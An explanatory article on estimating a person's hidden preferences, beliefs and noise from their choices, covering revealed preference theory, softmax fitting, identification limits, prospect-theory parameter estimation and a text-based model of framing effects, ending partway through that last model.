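# Inferring a Person's Hidden Preferences from Their Choices: Fitted Decision Parameters and the Limits of Inference

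## Choices, models of choice and hidden parameters

Inferring preferences from choices means using a record of what a person picked to estimate something unobservable, such as how much they dislike risk. Economists have worked on this since the 1930s, first with shopping baskets and later with gambles, cars and other choices. Psychologists fit similar models to laboratory tasks, often one participant at a time. Computer scientists took up the problem around 2000, calling it inverse reinforcement learning, because engineers who want a machine to do what people want can rarely write down what that is. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the economists' methods with the computer scientists' and conclude that the two fields began separately but converged on similar mathematics.

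A case from Denmark shows why researchers estimate hidden preferences even when they have a record of behaviour. The country has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so there is no record of how Danes buy cars under a low tax. Rawat and Rust recount how a team of economists estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. The team found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. They could not have made that forecast from past behaviour alone, because it required an estimate of preferences that stay the same when the tax changes.

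### One choice, four explanations

Suppose a woman can choose between 40 dollars for certain and a coin flip that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. She takes the 40 dollars. The flip's expected value, its average payoff over many repetitions, is 50 dollars, so she gives up 10 dollars on average.

She may dislike risk. Economists express this with a utility, a number that a model assigns to an outcome to represent how much the person values it. If her utility for money is its square root, 40 dollars are worth 6.3 to her and the flip is worth half of 10, or 5, so she prefers the sure 40 dollars. Risk sensitivity is the general term for how far a person's liking for an option departs from its average payoff because the payoff is uncertain.

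Or she may be indifferent to risk but have miscalculated the value of the flip as 30 dollars. That would be a matter of numeracy, the ability to understand and work with numbers and probabilities. A third possibility is that her arithmetic is correct but her belief about the coin is false. If she thinks heads comes up one time in three, the flip is worth about 33 dollars to her. Or she may have chosen carelessly, and would choose the flip if asked again.

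Her choice is the same in all four cases, but a financial adviser would want to know which one applies. The adviser should respect a dislike of risk, but correct an arithmetic mistake or a false belief.

### Revealed preference theory

The natural remedy is to look at more choices. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on choices alone and dropping utility, which economists of the time widely thought impossible to measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how the programme ended up producing the opposite of what it intended. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger version of Samuelson's restrictions on choice has the same consequences for demand as a utility function. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964; published in 1967) then showed how to build a utility function from a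 finite list of purchases.

A shopper who buys one basket when she could have had another for less money reveals that she prefers the first. Suppose apples cost 1 dollar each and loaves cost 2, and she spends 10 dollars on 2 apples and 4 loaves. She could have bought 4 apples and 2 loaves for 8 dollars, so she prefers the basket with more bread. The next week the prices are reversed, and she spends 10 dollars on 4 apples and 2 loaves when the basket with more bread would have cost 8, so now she prefers the one with more apples. No single ranking of baskets on which more food is better can produce both purchases.

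Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the condition that rules out such reversals, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Rank one purchase above another whenever the shopper could have afforded the other at the time. GARP holds if no chain of these rankings leads from a purchase A down to a purchase Z that she made when A would have cost strictly less. Afriat's theorem states that a list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best one affordable. The proof includes a recipe. For each purchase *t*, with basket *x* and prices *p*, a linear programme finds a utility level *u* and a positive weight λ (roughly, what an extra dollar was worth to her that day), and the utility of any basket at all is then

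$$U(x)=\min_t\,\bigl[u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x-x_t)\bigr].$$

Inferring this much from shopping receipts requires assumptions that the receipts do not supply. One is that shoppers prefer more to less. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some such assumption, a constant utility function fits every possible list of purchases, since a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets may buy anything.

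Choices also depend on beliefs. Economists who use the theory for consumer demand usually assume that shoppers have all the relevant information, which Beck notes amounts to assuming that all their beliefs are correct. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because she mistakes it for avocado. An observer who assumes she knew what it was would wrongly infer that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, and would predict her later choices badly.

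The basic theory also doesn't allow for mistakes. One careless purchase can violate GARP, and no later purchase can undo the violation. Dziewulski and colleagues discuss a 1973 approach, cost efficiency, which in effect measures how much wasted money one has to allow for before the contradictions disappear. For the shopper with the apples and loaves, this is a fifth of her spending. That figure gives the size of the inconsistency but doesn't show whether she was careless, changed her mind, or had guests the second week.

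### Putting chance into the model

Most researchers who fit models to individuals now treat choice as a matter of probability from the start. The part of the model that turns values into probabilities of choosing is the choice rule, and the usual one is the softmax, also called the logit or Boltzmann rule:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

Here *V(a)* is the value that the model assigns to option *a* (for a gamble, its average utility), and the sum runs over all the options on offer. The parameter β is choice consistency. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses its older name, inverse temperature. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the most valued option approaches 1. For example, a person who cares only about average payoffs values the 40 dollars at 40 and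 the coin flip at 50. If her β is 0.1 per dollar, the formula gives her a 27 per cent chance of choosing the 40 dollars, even though she values the coin flip more.

The meaning of the randomness is less settled than the formula. Wilson and Collins describe it as occasional mistakes, or exploration. In the economists' derivation, which Rawat and Rust give in full, the person always picks the best option, but the observer cannot see all her reasons (she needs cash for the bus, say). If those unseen reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution, her choices look exactly like a softmax to the observer. A low β could therefore mean that the person chooses carelessly or that the observer doesn't know enough about her reasons.

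### Fitting and testing

To fit a model is to search for the parameter values under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. Write θ for the parameters, here the curvature of the utility function and β. The likelihood of θ is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each choice the person made:

$$L(\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid\theta)$$

Suppose the woman with the coin faces the same offer ten times and takes the sure sum seven times. If the model puts her chance of taking it at 50 per cent, the likelihood of her record is 0.0010. At 70 per cent it is 0.0022, and at 90 per cent it falls to 0.0005. The best fit is therefore any θ that yields 70 per cent. In practice a computer adds the logarithms of the probabilities, because a product of hundreds of fractions can round to zero.

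The answer depends on what the analyst included in the model. An analyst who left out risk sensitivity would compare 40 with 50, find that no positive β makes the smaller number the more likely choice, and fit β = 0. Under the fitted model, the person chooses at random, when she may in fact consistently dislike gambles. This mismatch between the assumed model of how a person chooses and how the person really chooses is called misspecification, and the fitting procedure does not detect it.

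A close fit does not prove much either. Wilson and Collins give the extreme example of a model with one parameter for every choice, each set to the option the person took. Such a model fits the data perfectly but cannot predict new choices. Researchers therefore hold out some choices, fit the model to the rest, and score it on the held-out choices, where parameters that only record the fitted choices do not help.

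A second check, parameter recovery, tests the method more than the person. The researcher simulates choices from known parameter values, fits the model to those choices, and compares the fitted values with the known ones. They don't always match. For instance, very large values of β produce almost identical behaviour in most experiments, so fitting cannot distinguish them. Wilson and Collins call even a successful recovery a best case, because the simulated person follows the model and real people probably follow something more complicated.

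### Behaviour over time

Most of what people do comes in sequences, where one action sets up the next. A driver turns left at a bridge because of where the road leads. To model such sequences, researchers replace the single choice with a policy, a complete description of what the person does in every situation, and replace the utility of an outcome with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. They assume the person pursues the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The softmax still applies, but the value of an action now includes the rewards expected to follow from it. The process that turns the person's reward function into a policy, with all its errors and biases, is called the planner. The driver's planner would be imperfect if, for example, the driver sometimes forgot about roadworks and missed the best route.

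### Too few data, and the wrong kind

Inference from choices can fail in two ways, and collecting more data can fix only one of them. The econometrician Charles Manski distinguished the two problems in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992). Statistical inference concerns the conclusions that a finite sample supports, while identification concerns the conclusions that researchers could draw from a sample of unlimited size. Identification therefore sets an upper bound on what they can learn from any finite sample, as Manski notes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2025).

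Too little data is the easy problem, because observing more choices narrows the estimate. If a person takes the sure option in 7 of 10 choices, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true rate of choosing it runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. With 700 of 1,000, it runs from about 67 to 73 per cent.

But suppose the rate is known to be exactly 70 per cent. A square-root utility with a β of 0.64 gives that rate, and so does a much more sharply curved utility, the fourth root, with a β of 0.91. Repeating the same offer, even a million times, would not distinguish between these two pairs of parameters. Lowering the sure sum to 20 dollars would in this case, because the first pair implies that she takes it 42 per cent of the time and the second implies 62 per cent.

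Beliefs are harder to get at. Compare a woman who thinks the coin is fair and whose utility is money raised to the power 0.63 with another who has no aversion to risk at all and believes that heads comes up one time in three. Leave chance aside for a moment, so that each always takes the option she values more. Then both value the flip at a third of its prize, whatever the prize is. They will refuse the same flips and accept the same flips at 100 dollars, at 200 and at 10,000. The choices do rule some things out, for instance that she is indifferent to risk and also thinks the coin fair, but they leave a whole curve of combinations of belief and utility standing. Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data only narrow it to a set in this way. (Put the softmax back in and the two women would differ slightly, though only because of what the formula implies about how noise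 changes with the stakes.)

A different kind of evidence can separate them. If the same 100 dollars is offered on tails, the woman who thinks the coin favours tails now takes the flip over the sure 40, and the woman who dislikes risk turns it down as before. One could also ask them what they expect. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) observes that choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that economists commonly get round this by assuming what people expect. He argues that they would do better to ask people for their subjective probabilities.

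Sometimes researchers can instead assume they know a person's goal and infer the person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention research on professional tennis players, where researchers can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game. With the reward fixed and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, researchers can infer from the directions of the serves what the players believe about their chances.

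The problem is worse for sequences of actions. Rawat and Rust show that an analyst who places no restrictions on the reward function can always define the reward of an action as the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Under this definition the recorded behaviour is optimal and the fit is perfect. In the driver's case, the model gives her a liking for turning left at that bridge but no destination. More trips on the same roads, including held-out ones, will never provide evidence against the model, because it reproduces her policy exactly. But if the road beyond the bridge closes, she will take another route to work and the model will still predict a left turn.

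People who work on these problems broadly accept that such gaps exist, but they disagree about what the gaps mean for a number fitted to someone's choices. Many psychologists and economists hold that a well-fitted model measures the person, and they use models such as prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, for that purpose. Others hold that predicting choices is enough, whether or not the parameters are real. Inverse reinforcement learning began from a third view, that people act rationally enough for their behaviour to reveal the reward they pursue. A fourth view is that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors, however much of it one collects. These views differ on how much an observer must already assume about a person's beliefs and mistakes before her choices are evidence of what she wants, and on what could justify those assumptions.

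## The view that a well-fitted model measures the person

Structural estimation means fitting a model of how people choose to one person's choices and treating the fitted parameters as facts about that person. Economists and psychologists who use it accept that choices alone don't fully reveal a person's preferences, but they can reply that any measurement of something hidden depends on a theory. A doctor who measures blood pressure with an inflated cuff relies on a theory of how arteries behave under pressure. She trusts the reading because it agrees with other evidence and helps predict who will fall ill. On this view, a risk parameter deserves the same trust if it passes the same kind of test.

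Fitted parameters improve on a simple count mainly by separating influences on choice that the count combines. Two people who take the sure 40 dollars equally often may differ in how much they dislike risk and in how carefully they choose. They will then behave differently when the offer changes, and a model with separate parameters for risk sensitivity and choice consistency can forecast the difference.

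Parameters also let researchers compare one person across settings. Financial advisers manage roughly 30 trillion dollars for American households, and economists usually assume that advisers have the same attitude to a client's risks as to their own. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants spent some of their own money on lotteries or delayed payments for someone else. Most commonly, they were more averse to risk and more impatient when choosing for the other person than for themselves. When the researchers left one question out of the fitting and predicted its answer, their predictions were better with these costly choices than with the usual design, in which choosing for someone else costs nothing.

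Some psychologists also look for the mental process behind each parameter. In *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (2018), Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues propose that a person's fitted loss aversion and sensitivity to probabilities reflect what the person pays attention to. Someone who keeps looking at the possible loss would then choose as if losses weighed more. If this is right, a record of what people look at would let researchers check the parameters against something other than the choices themselves.

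### Expected utility and prospect theory

The simplest model of this kind is expected utility with a power function. It raises each payoff *x* to a power α and weights the result by its probability *p*:

$$U=\sum_i p_i\,x_i^{\alpha}$$

When α is 1, the person values a gamble at its average payoff. When α is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, so the person avoids risk. When α is above 1, the person seeks risk. A single α can't explain why someone buys both insurance and lottery tickets, because buying insurance requires an α below 1 and buying tickets requires one above 1.

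Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and a revised version, cumulative prospect theory, in 1992. In their account people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, fit a common version, which gives an outcome the value

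$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

The parameter α is again the curvature, and λ is loss aversion. With λ at 2, losing 10 dollars hurts twice as much as gaining 10 dollars pleases. The theory also replaces each probability with a weight:

$$w(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

If γ and δ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. A γ below 1 bends the curve into an inverse S, which overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. Raising δ lifts the whole curve. Gains and losses each have their own γ and δ.

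For a gamble that wins *x* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *y*, the total value is

$$V=w^{+}(p)\,x^{\alpha}-\lambda\,w^{-}(1-p)\,y^{\alpha}$$

If both outcomes are gains, the larger one gets the weight *w(p)* and the smaller one gets 1 − *w(p)*. For longer lists of gains, each gain's weight is the weight for doing at least that well minus the weight for doing strictly better, and "cumulative" refers to this rule. A softmax with parameter β then turns values into choice probabilities, which brings the model to seven parameters per person.

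Scheibehenne and Pachur fitted the model to 64 people who had each chosen between 138 pairs of lotteries in a session. The median estimates were 0.52 for α, 1.12 for λ and 0.46 for β, and for gains they were 0.69 for γ and 0.84 for δ. Someone with these values would treat a 1 per cent chance of winning like 3 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance like 79 per cent. Suppose this person could choose between a 90 per cent chance of 100 dollars and a 10 per cent chance of 1,000. The two options would have subjective values of 8.7 and 5.7. The person would choose the first about 80 per cent of the time, though its average payoff is 10 dollars lower.

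The names of the parameters can mislead. A λ of 1.12 suggests that a person minds losses only slightly more than they enjoy gains. But the median δ for losses was 2.46, so the same person would give a weight of 0.71 to an even chance of losing, against 0.46 for an even chance of winning. When they toss a coin to win or lose 10 dollars, the loss counts about 1.7 times as much as the gain. Most of that difference comes from the weighting function, so a researcher who reported only λ would miss it.

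### Fitting one person

Maximum likelihood estimation starts with a guess at the parameters. A computer calculates the likelihood of the person's choices under that guess, adjusts the guess, and repeats these steps as long as the likelihood improves. Because this search can get stuck on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, first search widely and then refine the best candidate in small steps.

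The woman in the earlier example chose the sure 40 dollars over the coin flip in 7 of 10 trials. With an α of 0.7, the 40 dollars are worth 13.2 to her and the flip 12.6. Because these values are so close, the model requires a fairly high consistency, a β of 1.27, to produce 70 per cent safe choices. The square-root utility, an α of 0.5, produces the same rate with a β of 0.64.

The two pairs of parameters give different predictions when the sure sum is lowered to 30 dollars. Under the first pair, the sure sum is worth 10.8, well below the flip, so the model predicts that she takes it about 10 per cent of the time. Under the second pair, it is worth 5.5, still more than the flip, so the model predicts that she takes it 58 per cent of the time. If she takes the 30 dollars in 6 of 10 trials, the best fit to all twenty choices is an α of 0.46 and a β of 0.65.

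| α | β | Predicted rate of taking 40 | Predicted rate of taking 30 | Probability of her 20 choices, relative to the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.27 | 70% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 70% | 58% | 99% |
| 0.46 | 0.65 | 70% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 66% | 64% | 93% |

Asking the right question has nearly ruled out the first pair. The last row is still a problem, because an α of 0.2 describes a far more risk-averse person and fits almost as well as the best estimate. Twenty choices between two offers are too few to make that estimate reliable.

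### Choosing the next question

Adaptive questioning uses each answer to decide what to ask next. The researcher starts with a probability for every candidate set of parameters θ. For each question *q* that they could ask, they compute how much the answer should reduce their uncertainty:

$$I(q)=H\Bigl(\sum_\theta p(\theta)P_q(\theta)\Bigr)-\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,H\bigl(P_q(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here *P* is the predicted chance that the person takes the sure sum, and *H* is the uncertainty of a two-way choice, which is 1 bit at fifty-fifty and 0 when the answer is certain. The score is the total uncertainty about the answer minus the part that would remain even if the researcher knew the parameters, which is the person's own noise. The researcher asks the question with the highest score, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeats.

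Suppose the researcher has narrowed the woman's parameters down to two pairs, one with an α of 0.7 and the other with an α of 0.5, and thinks them equally likely. Offering her 40 dollars again would provide no information, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. Offering 30 dollars would provide an expected 0.20 bits, and offering 25 would provide 0.25. If she takes the 30 dollars once, the odds move from even to nearly six to one in favour of an α of 0.5.

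Researchers can also plan a set of questions in advance in a similar way. Garagnani (2023), in *The predictive power of risk elicitation tasks*, used optimal design theory to pick a fixed list of lotteries. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* proposes measuring how much a model's predictions change when a parameter changes, and applies this to cumulative prospect theory. If the predictions barely change, the choices provide little information about that parameter. Which parameters this affects depends on the experiment.

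All of this assumes the model is right. An adaptive procedure designed to estimate only curvature and consistency doesn't test whether a woman believes the coin is biased, so it may never offer her the 100 dollars on tails, the question that would reveal her belief. Its estimate of her curvature can then be precise but reflect her belief about the coin instead of her preferences.

### Letting the group inform the individual

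Hierarchical fitting gets more from a short record by using what researchers know about other people. It assumes that individual parameters come from a distribution over the group, with a mean μ and a spread σ, and estimates the group and its members together:

$$p(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N,\mu,\sigma\mid\text{choices})\propto p(\mu,\sigma)\prod_{i=1}^{N}L_i(\theta_i)\,g(\theta_i\mid\mu,\sigma)$$

*L* is each person's likelihood as before, and *g* says how common such parameters are in the group.

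If the other participants' curvatures average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an α of 0.2 for the woman with the twenty choices would be four standard deviations below the mean. On a bell curve, that is more than a thousand times less likely than an α of 0.46. Her own choices could hardly distinguish the two values, so the information that favours the higher one comes from the group. Combining her choices with the group's distribution also raises her estimate, to about 0.56 if the group provides no information about her consistency. Statisticians call this pull towards the group average "shrinkage". It is strongest for people whose choices reveal little and for those whose separate estimates lie far from everyone else's.

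In *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Murphy and ten Brincke explain that population-level information helps choose between sets of parameters that fit a person's choices almost equally well. They found that using it made individual estimates significantly more reliable than other common methods did. In *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011) developed a fully Bayesian version, which gives a distribution of plausible values for each person rather than the single best value that maximum likelihood gives. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* (2025) allows each kind of gamble (gains, losses and mixtures of the two) its own level of noise, so the model doesn't assume that a person is equally consistent in all three.

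Whether pooling helps depends on how predictions are scored. Scheibehenne and Pachur used the first of their two sessions to predict choices in the second, a week later. The hierarchical estimates predicted better by a likelihood-based score, but the average probability that the model gave to the choices people went on to make differed by less than 0.003 between the methods. Participants with extreme separate estimates also tended to have similar ones the following week, so shrinkage had treated at least some real differences between people as error. That is a smaller problem for an analyst describing a group than for one advising an unusual client.

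### Which parameters survive recovery tests

Parameter recovery is the hardest technical test of the measurement view. Nilsson and colleagues found that their hierarchical method recovered the true values somewhat more accurately than separate maximum likelihood fits. But Scheibehenne and Pachur note that the simulated people all shared the same parameters, which is the best possible case for a method that pulls individual estimates towards the group mean.

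Curvature and consistency are the usual trouble. In Scheibehenne and Pachur's own fit of prospect theory, the group-level estimates of the two had a correlation of –0.92, so the data supported a high α with a low β about as well as the reverse. The cause is arithmetic. The softmax multiplies β by the difference in value between the options, and α sets the size of that difference. Between 50 and 100 dollars it is 2.9 when α is 0.5 and 9.7 when α is 0.7, so β must fall by two-thirds to keep the choice probabilities where they were. (In the coin example α and β rose together, because there a higher α nearly closed the gap between the two options.)

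Nilsson and colleagues found that the estimate of loss aversion, λ, can also be badly distorted when gains and losses are given separate curvatures, so Scheibehenne and Pachur used a single curvature, α, for both. This makes λ easier to estimate, but it assumes that a person's sensitivity diminishes equally fast for gains and losses.

A better experiment can in principle remove such trade-offs, but Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, shows why that may not be enough in practice. He simulated choices with unstated probabilities, so the model had to infer beliefs and utilities together. Because he had fixed the scale of utility, the model recovered choice consistency well, and his 90 per cent intervals contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations. It did not recover beliefs and utilities well, because a change in one could offset a change in the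 other. Helzner then added lotteries with stated probabilities. He proved that these make the utilities identifiable, but at realistic sample sizes they narrowed the intervals by less than 1 per cent. Unlimited choices would solve the problem, but people in experiments make only a few dozen or a few hundred.

Adding parameters to a model usually makes recovery worse, and more so for some parameters than others. Stanley and colleagues studied social preferences with a game in which one player picks between two ways of paying both players. They simulated 73 players making 60 choices each, under models with one to nine parameters, and correlated the true parameter values with the recovered ones. The average correlation was 0.97 with one parameter, 0.67 with four and 0.44 with nine, though it did not fall at every step (it was higher with seven parameters than with six). In the seven-parameter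 model, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.86 for the weights that players put on their own and the other player's payoff, but only 0.39 for the exponent for the player's own payoff, the counterpart of α.

A correlation of 0.39 is too low to tell one player from another, but the group average can still be accurate. When Stanley and colleagues simulated new choices from the parameters they had fitted to 73 real participants, the recovered group means were mostly close to the means used in the simulation. The mean for the exponent on the other player's payoff had almost no bias. So the same study can support a claim about how people in general respond to larger payoffs without justifying a claim about a particular participant's exponent.

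### The gambles shape the answer

Before trusting a parameter, a researcher also has to decide that it belongs in the model. The usual methods penalise a model for each parameter it contains or test it on held-out choices. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, argues that both can go wrong because a model's flexibility depends partly on the gambles. His measure of flexibility considers every set of answers *u* that an experiment could produce, finds the best fit to each, and adds up the probabilities:

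$$\text{COMP}=\log\sum_u P_{\hat\theta(u)}(u)$$

A model that can fit almost any answers well scores high, and a rigid one scores low.

Cueva compared two one-parameter explanations of risk aversion, one in which people have a curved utility for money and treat probabilities correctly, and one in which they value money linearly but distort probabilities. He simulated people stating how much each of 50 lotteries was worth to them, then checked how often five-fold cross-validation (holding out a fifth of the answers at a time) picked the explanation that had produced the data.

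| Set of lotteries | Flexibility of the curvature model | Flexibility of the weighting model | Correct picks when curvature is true | Correct picks when weighting is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2.50 | 2.18 | 97% | 97% |
| Narrow range of payoffs | 0.19 | 2.18 | 56% | 97% |
| Narrow range of probabilities | 1.97 | 0.04 | 99% | 49% |

When the payoffs are all similar, changing the curvature barely changes the predictions, so the curvature model is rigid and its one parameter is hard to estimate. Its predictions for held-out answers therefore vary with the noise in the answers used to fit it. The weighting model's predictions are steadier, so it often predicts the held-out answers better even though it is the wrong model. Success on held-out choices is therefore weaker evidence for a parameter than it seems. Cueva's alternative adds COMP to the misfit as a penalty, and it picked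 the true model at least 94 per cent of the time in all three designs. Since COMP doesn't depend on the answers, researchers can compute it before recruiting anyone and change the lotteries if one explanation has an unfair advantage.

The choice of method also matters for real people. Cueva reanalysed the answers of 179 people in Zurich who had each valued 50 lotteries. Cross-validation selected a model with curved values for 106 of them. Cueva's method selected one for 28, and assigned most of the others to models in which people only distort probabilities. So whether dozens of these people have any curvature to measure depends on a statistical convention.

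Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas for social preferences. A single formula, with parameters fitted to each person, achieved 95 per cent of the improvement over chance that came from giving each participant their own best formula. This gives some support to the hope of placing people on a common scale, but the result depends on the choice of formula. A standard model of inequality aversion, which economists have used since 1999, achieved only about a third of the improvement.

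### How much an individual estimate adds

If a fitted parameter measures the person, it should predict that person's new choices better than a rule that ignores who is choosing. Garagnani tested this with two online samples of about 400 people each. Participants did short tasks that economists commonly use to measure risk attitudes. In one, they made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and in another, they decided how much of a sum to keep and how much to put into a risky investment. He converted each person's answers into a risk parameter and used it to predict 32 separate lottery choices.

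Estimates from the list correctly predicted 67 per cent of the choices in the first sample and 69 per cent in the second, and those from the investment task predicted 67 and 70 per cent. The assumption that everyone picks the higher average payoff was right 65 per cent of the time in both samples. The individual estimates therefore got between half a choice and one and a half choices more right out of 32. Estimates from a third task, a single pick from six gambles, were right 61 per cent of the time, less often than that assumption.

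A defender of structural estimation would object that these tasks are too short to give a usable seven-parameter fit. The investment task is one decision, and over a third of participants invested nothing, half or everything, which translates into extreme or uninformative parameters. The objection is fair, but many of the risk parameters that economists report come from short tasks like these.

Hit rates also have a ceiling. The woman takes the 40 dollars 70 per cent of the time, so even a perfect account of her preferences will mispredict her choice in three trials out of ten. A score of 70 per cent could therefore mean a poor measurement or a good measurement of an inconsistent person. Repeating some of the test questions would help to distinguish the two, because it shows how well each person's earlier answers predict their later ones.

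## An example that fits numeracy and risk sensitivity to written problems

Expected utility and prospect theory start from payoffs and probabilities that an analyst has already turned into numbers. People usually encounter risks described in words, and the wording affects what they choose. Mar and Liu (2022), in *From Cognitive to Computational Modeling*, built a model that takes the text of a problem as input and has three parameters fitted to each person, two of which they call numeracy and risk sensitivity. Its language technology is outdated, but the model is simple enough to work through by hand, so it is a good test of whether a parameter measures what its name suggests.

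### The disease problem

The model builds on an example that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. One group of participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. Programme A saves 200 people. Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. A second group chose between the same options described as losses. Under programme C, 400 people die. Under D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D, yet 72 per cent of the first group chose A over B and 78 per cent of the second chose D over C.

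Psychologists call this reversal a framing effect, because only the description of the problem changes. Mar and Liu call it the Allais paradox, which is a different effect in which the gambles themselves change. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, give the standard version of the paradox. Many people prefer a sure 1 million dollars to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. The first preference requires 0.11*u*(1) to be greater than 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0), where *u* is the utility of a sum in millions, and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function allows both.

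Fuzzy-trace theory, which Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna proposed in the 1990s, offers an explanation of both effects. According to the theory, people store a problem's exact wording and numbers along with its gist, a simple version of its meaning, and prefer to decide by the gist. In *Formalizing Risky Choice with a Logistic Model of Fuzzy Trace Theory* (2015), Broniatowski and Reyna distinguish three levels of precision. The categorical level separates only some from none, the ordinal level separates more from less, and the interval level uses the actual numbers to compute an expected value.

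In the disease problem, the options have equal expected values, and the ordinal comparison doesn't favour either one because the option with the better chance has the smaller benefit. The choice then depends on the categories. Saving some people sounds better than perhaps saving none, which favours A. In the loss version, the possibility that no one dies sounds better than some people dying, which favours D.

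Researchers can test the theory by cutting part of the problem's text. Without the words about saving no one, programme B has the same expected value, but the text no longer contrasts saving some people with saving none. Broniatowski and Reyna report that the framing effect disappeared in several experiments after this cut. When researchers kept those words and cut the ones about saving everyone, the effect roughly doubled in log odds. Prospect theory predicts no change in either case.

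More recent evidence suggests that categories are only part of the explanation. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, described every option in full, for example as 200 people saved and 400 not saved. None of the three versions of fuzzy-trace theory that he tested predicts a framing effect in that case. The 477 American adults in the study still chose the gamble more often in the loss version (35 per cent of choices) than in the gain version (25 per cent).

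### A vote between levels

David Broniatowski and Reyna turned the theory into a formula, which they tested most fully in *A formal model of fuzzy-trace theory* (2018). Each level votes −1 for the sure option, +1 for the gamble, or 0 if it has no preference. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing the gamble is

$$P(\text{gamble})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[a(x_1+x_2+x_3)+b]}}$$

where the *x*s are the three votes, *a* is the strength of the votes and *b* is a general leaning towards risk. Broniatowski and Reyna (2016), in *Process Modeling of Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, estimated an *a* of 0.89 and a *b* of 0.22 from earlier studies. With these values, 34 per cent of people should gamble in the gain version of the disease problem and 75 per cent in the loss version.

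Those two rates determine *a* and *b*, because the gap between the frames, in log odds, is always 2*a*. But *a*, which works much like choice consistency in the formula, combines numeracy and need for cognition, a person's tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. The two rates can't show how much of *a* comes from each trait.

Broniatowski and Reyna also estimated that 59 per cent of participants were numerate. They assumed that people who are not numerate follow the frame, while numerate people follow their own attitude to risk. On that assumption, the 41-point gap between the frames equals the percentage who are not numerate, leaving 59 per cent who are. The estimate therefore restates the size of the framing effect and involves no test of anyone's arithmetic.

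### Mar and Liu's automated version

In the voting model, a researcher has to work out the gist of each option. Mar and Liu trained a neural network to do this, using 22,601 news articles from 46 categories, such as travel and death. The network assigns each option to a category and scores the category by how positive its articles are. Travel scored very badly, because the articles date from February to April 2020, when the pandemic was beginning. The model uses the same scores for every participant, so travel scores very badly even for a student who loves it.

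The personal parameters come in next. Write *c* for the category's score, *m* for the option's expected value and *Q* for the number of quantities in its description. The model draws a category value and an interval value for each option:

$$CU\sim\text{Logistic}\bigl(c,\;(1-\text{NFC})\,|c|\bigr)$$

$$IU=X\cdot CU,\qquad X\sim\text{Logistic}\bigl(m,\;Q\,(1-\text{NUM})\,|m|\bigr)$$

The logistic distribution is a bell-shaped curve, here given by its centre and its spread. NFC is need for cognition and NUM is numeracy, and both lie between 0 and 1. The lower a person's need for cognition, the noisier the category value. The lower their numeracy, the noisier the expected value, especially for options with several quantities. If the same option comes out ahead on both values, the model chooses it. If the two values favour different options, the model takes the gamble with probability

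$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-RS}}$$

where RS is risk sensitivity. It runs from −3 to 3, so *r* runs from about 5 to 95 per cent.

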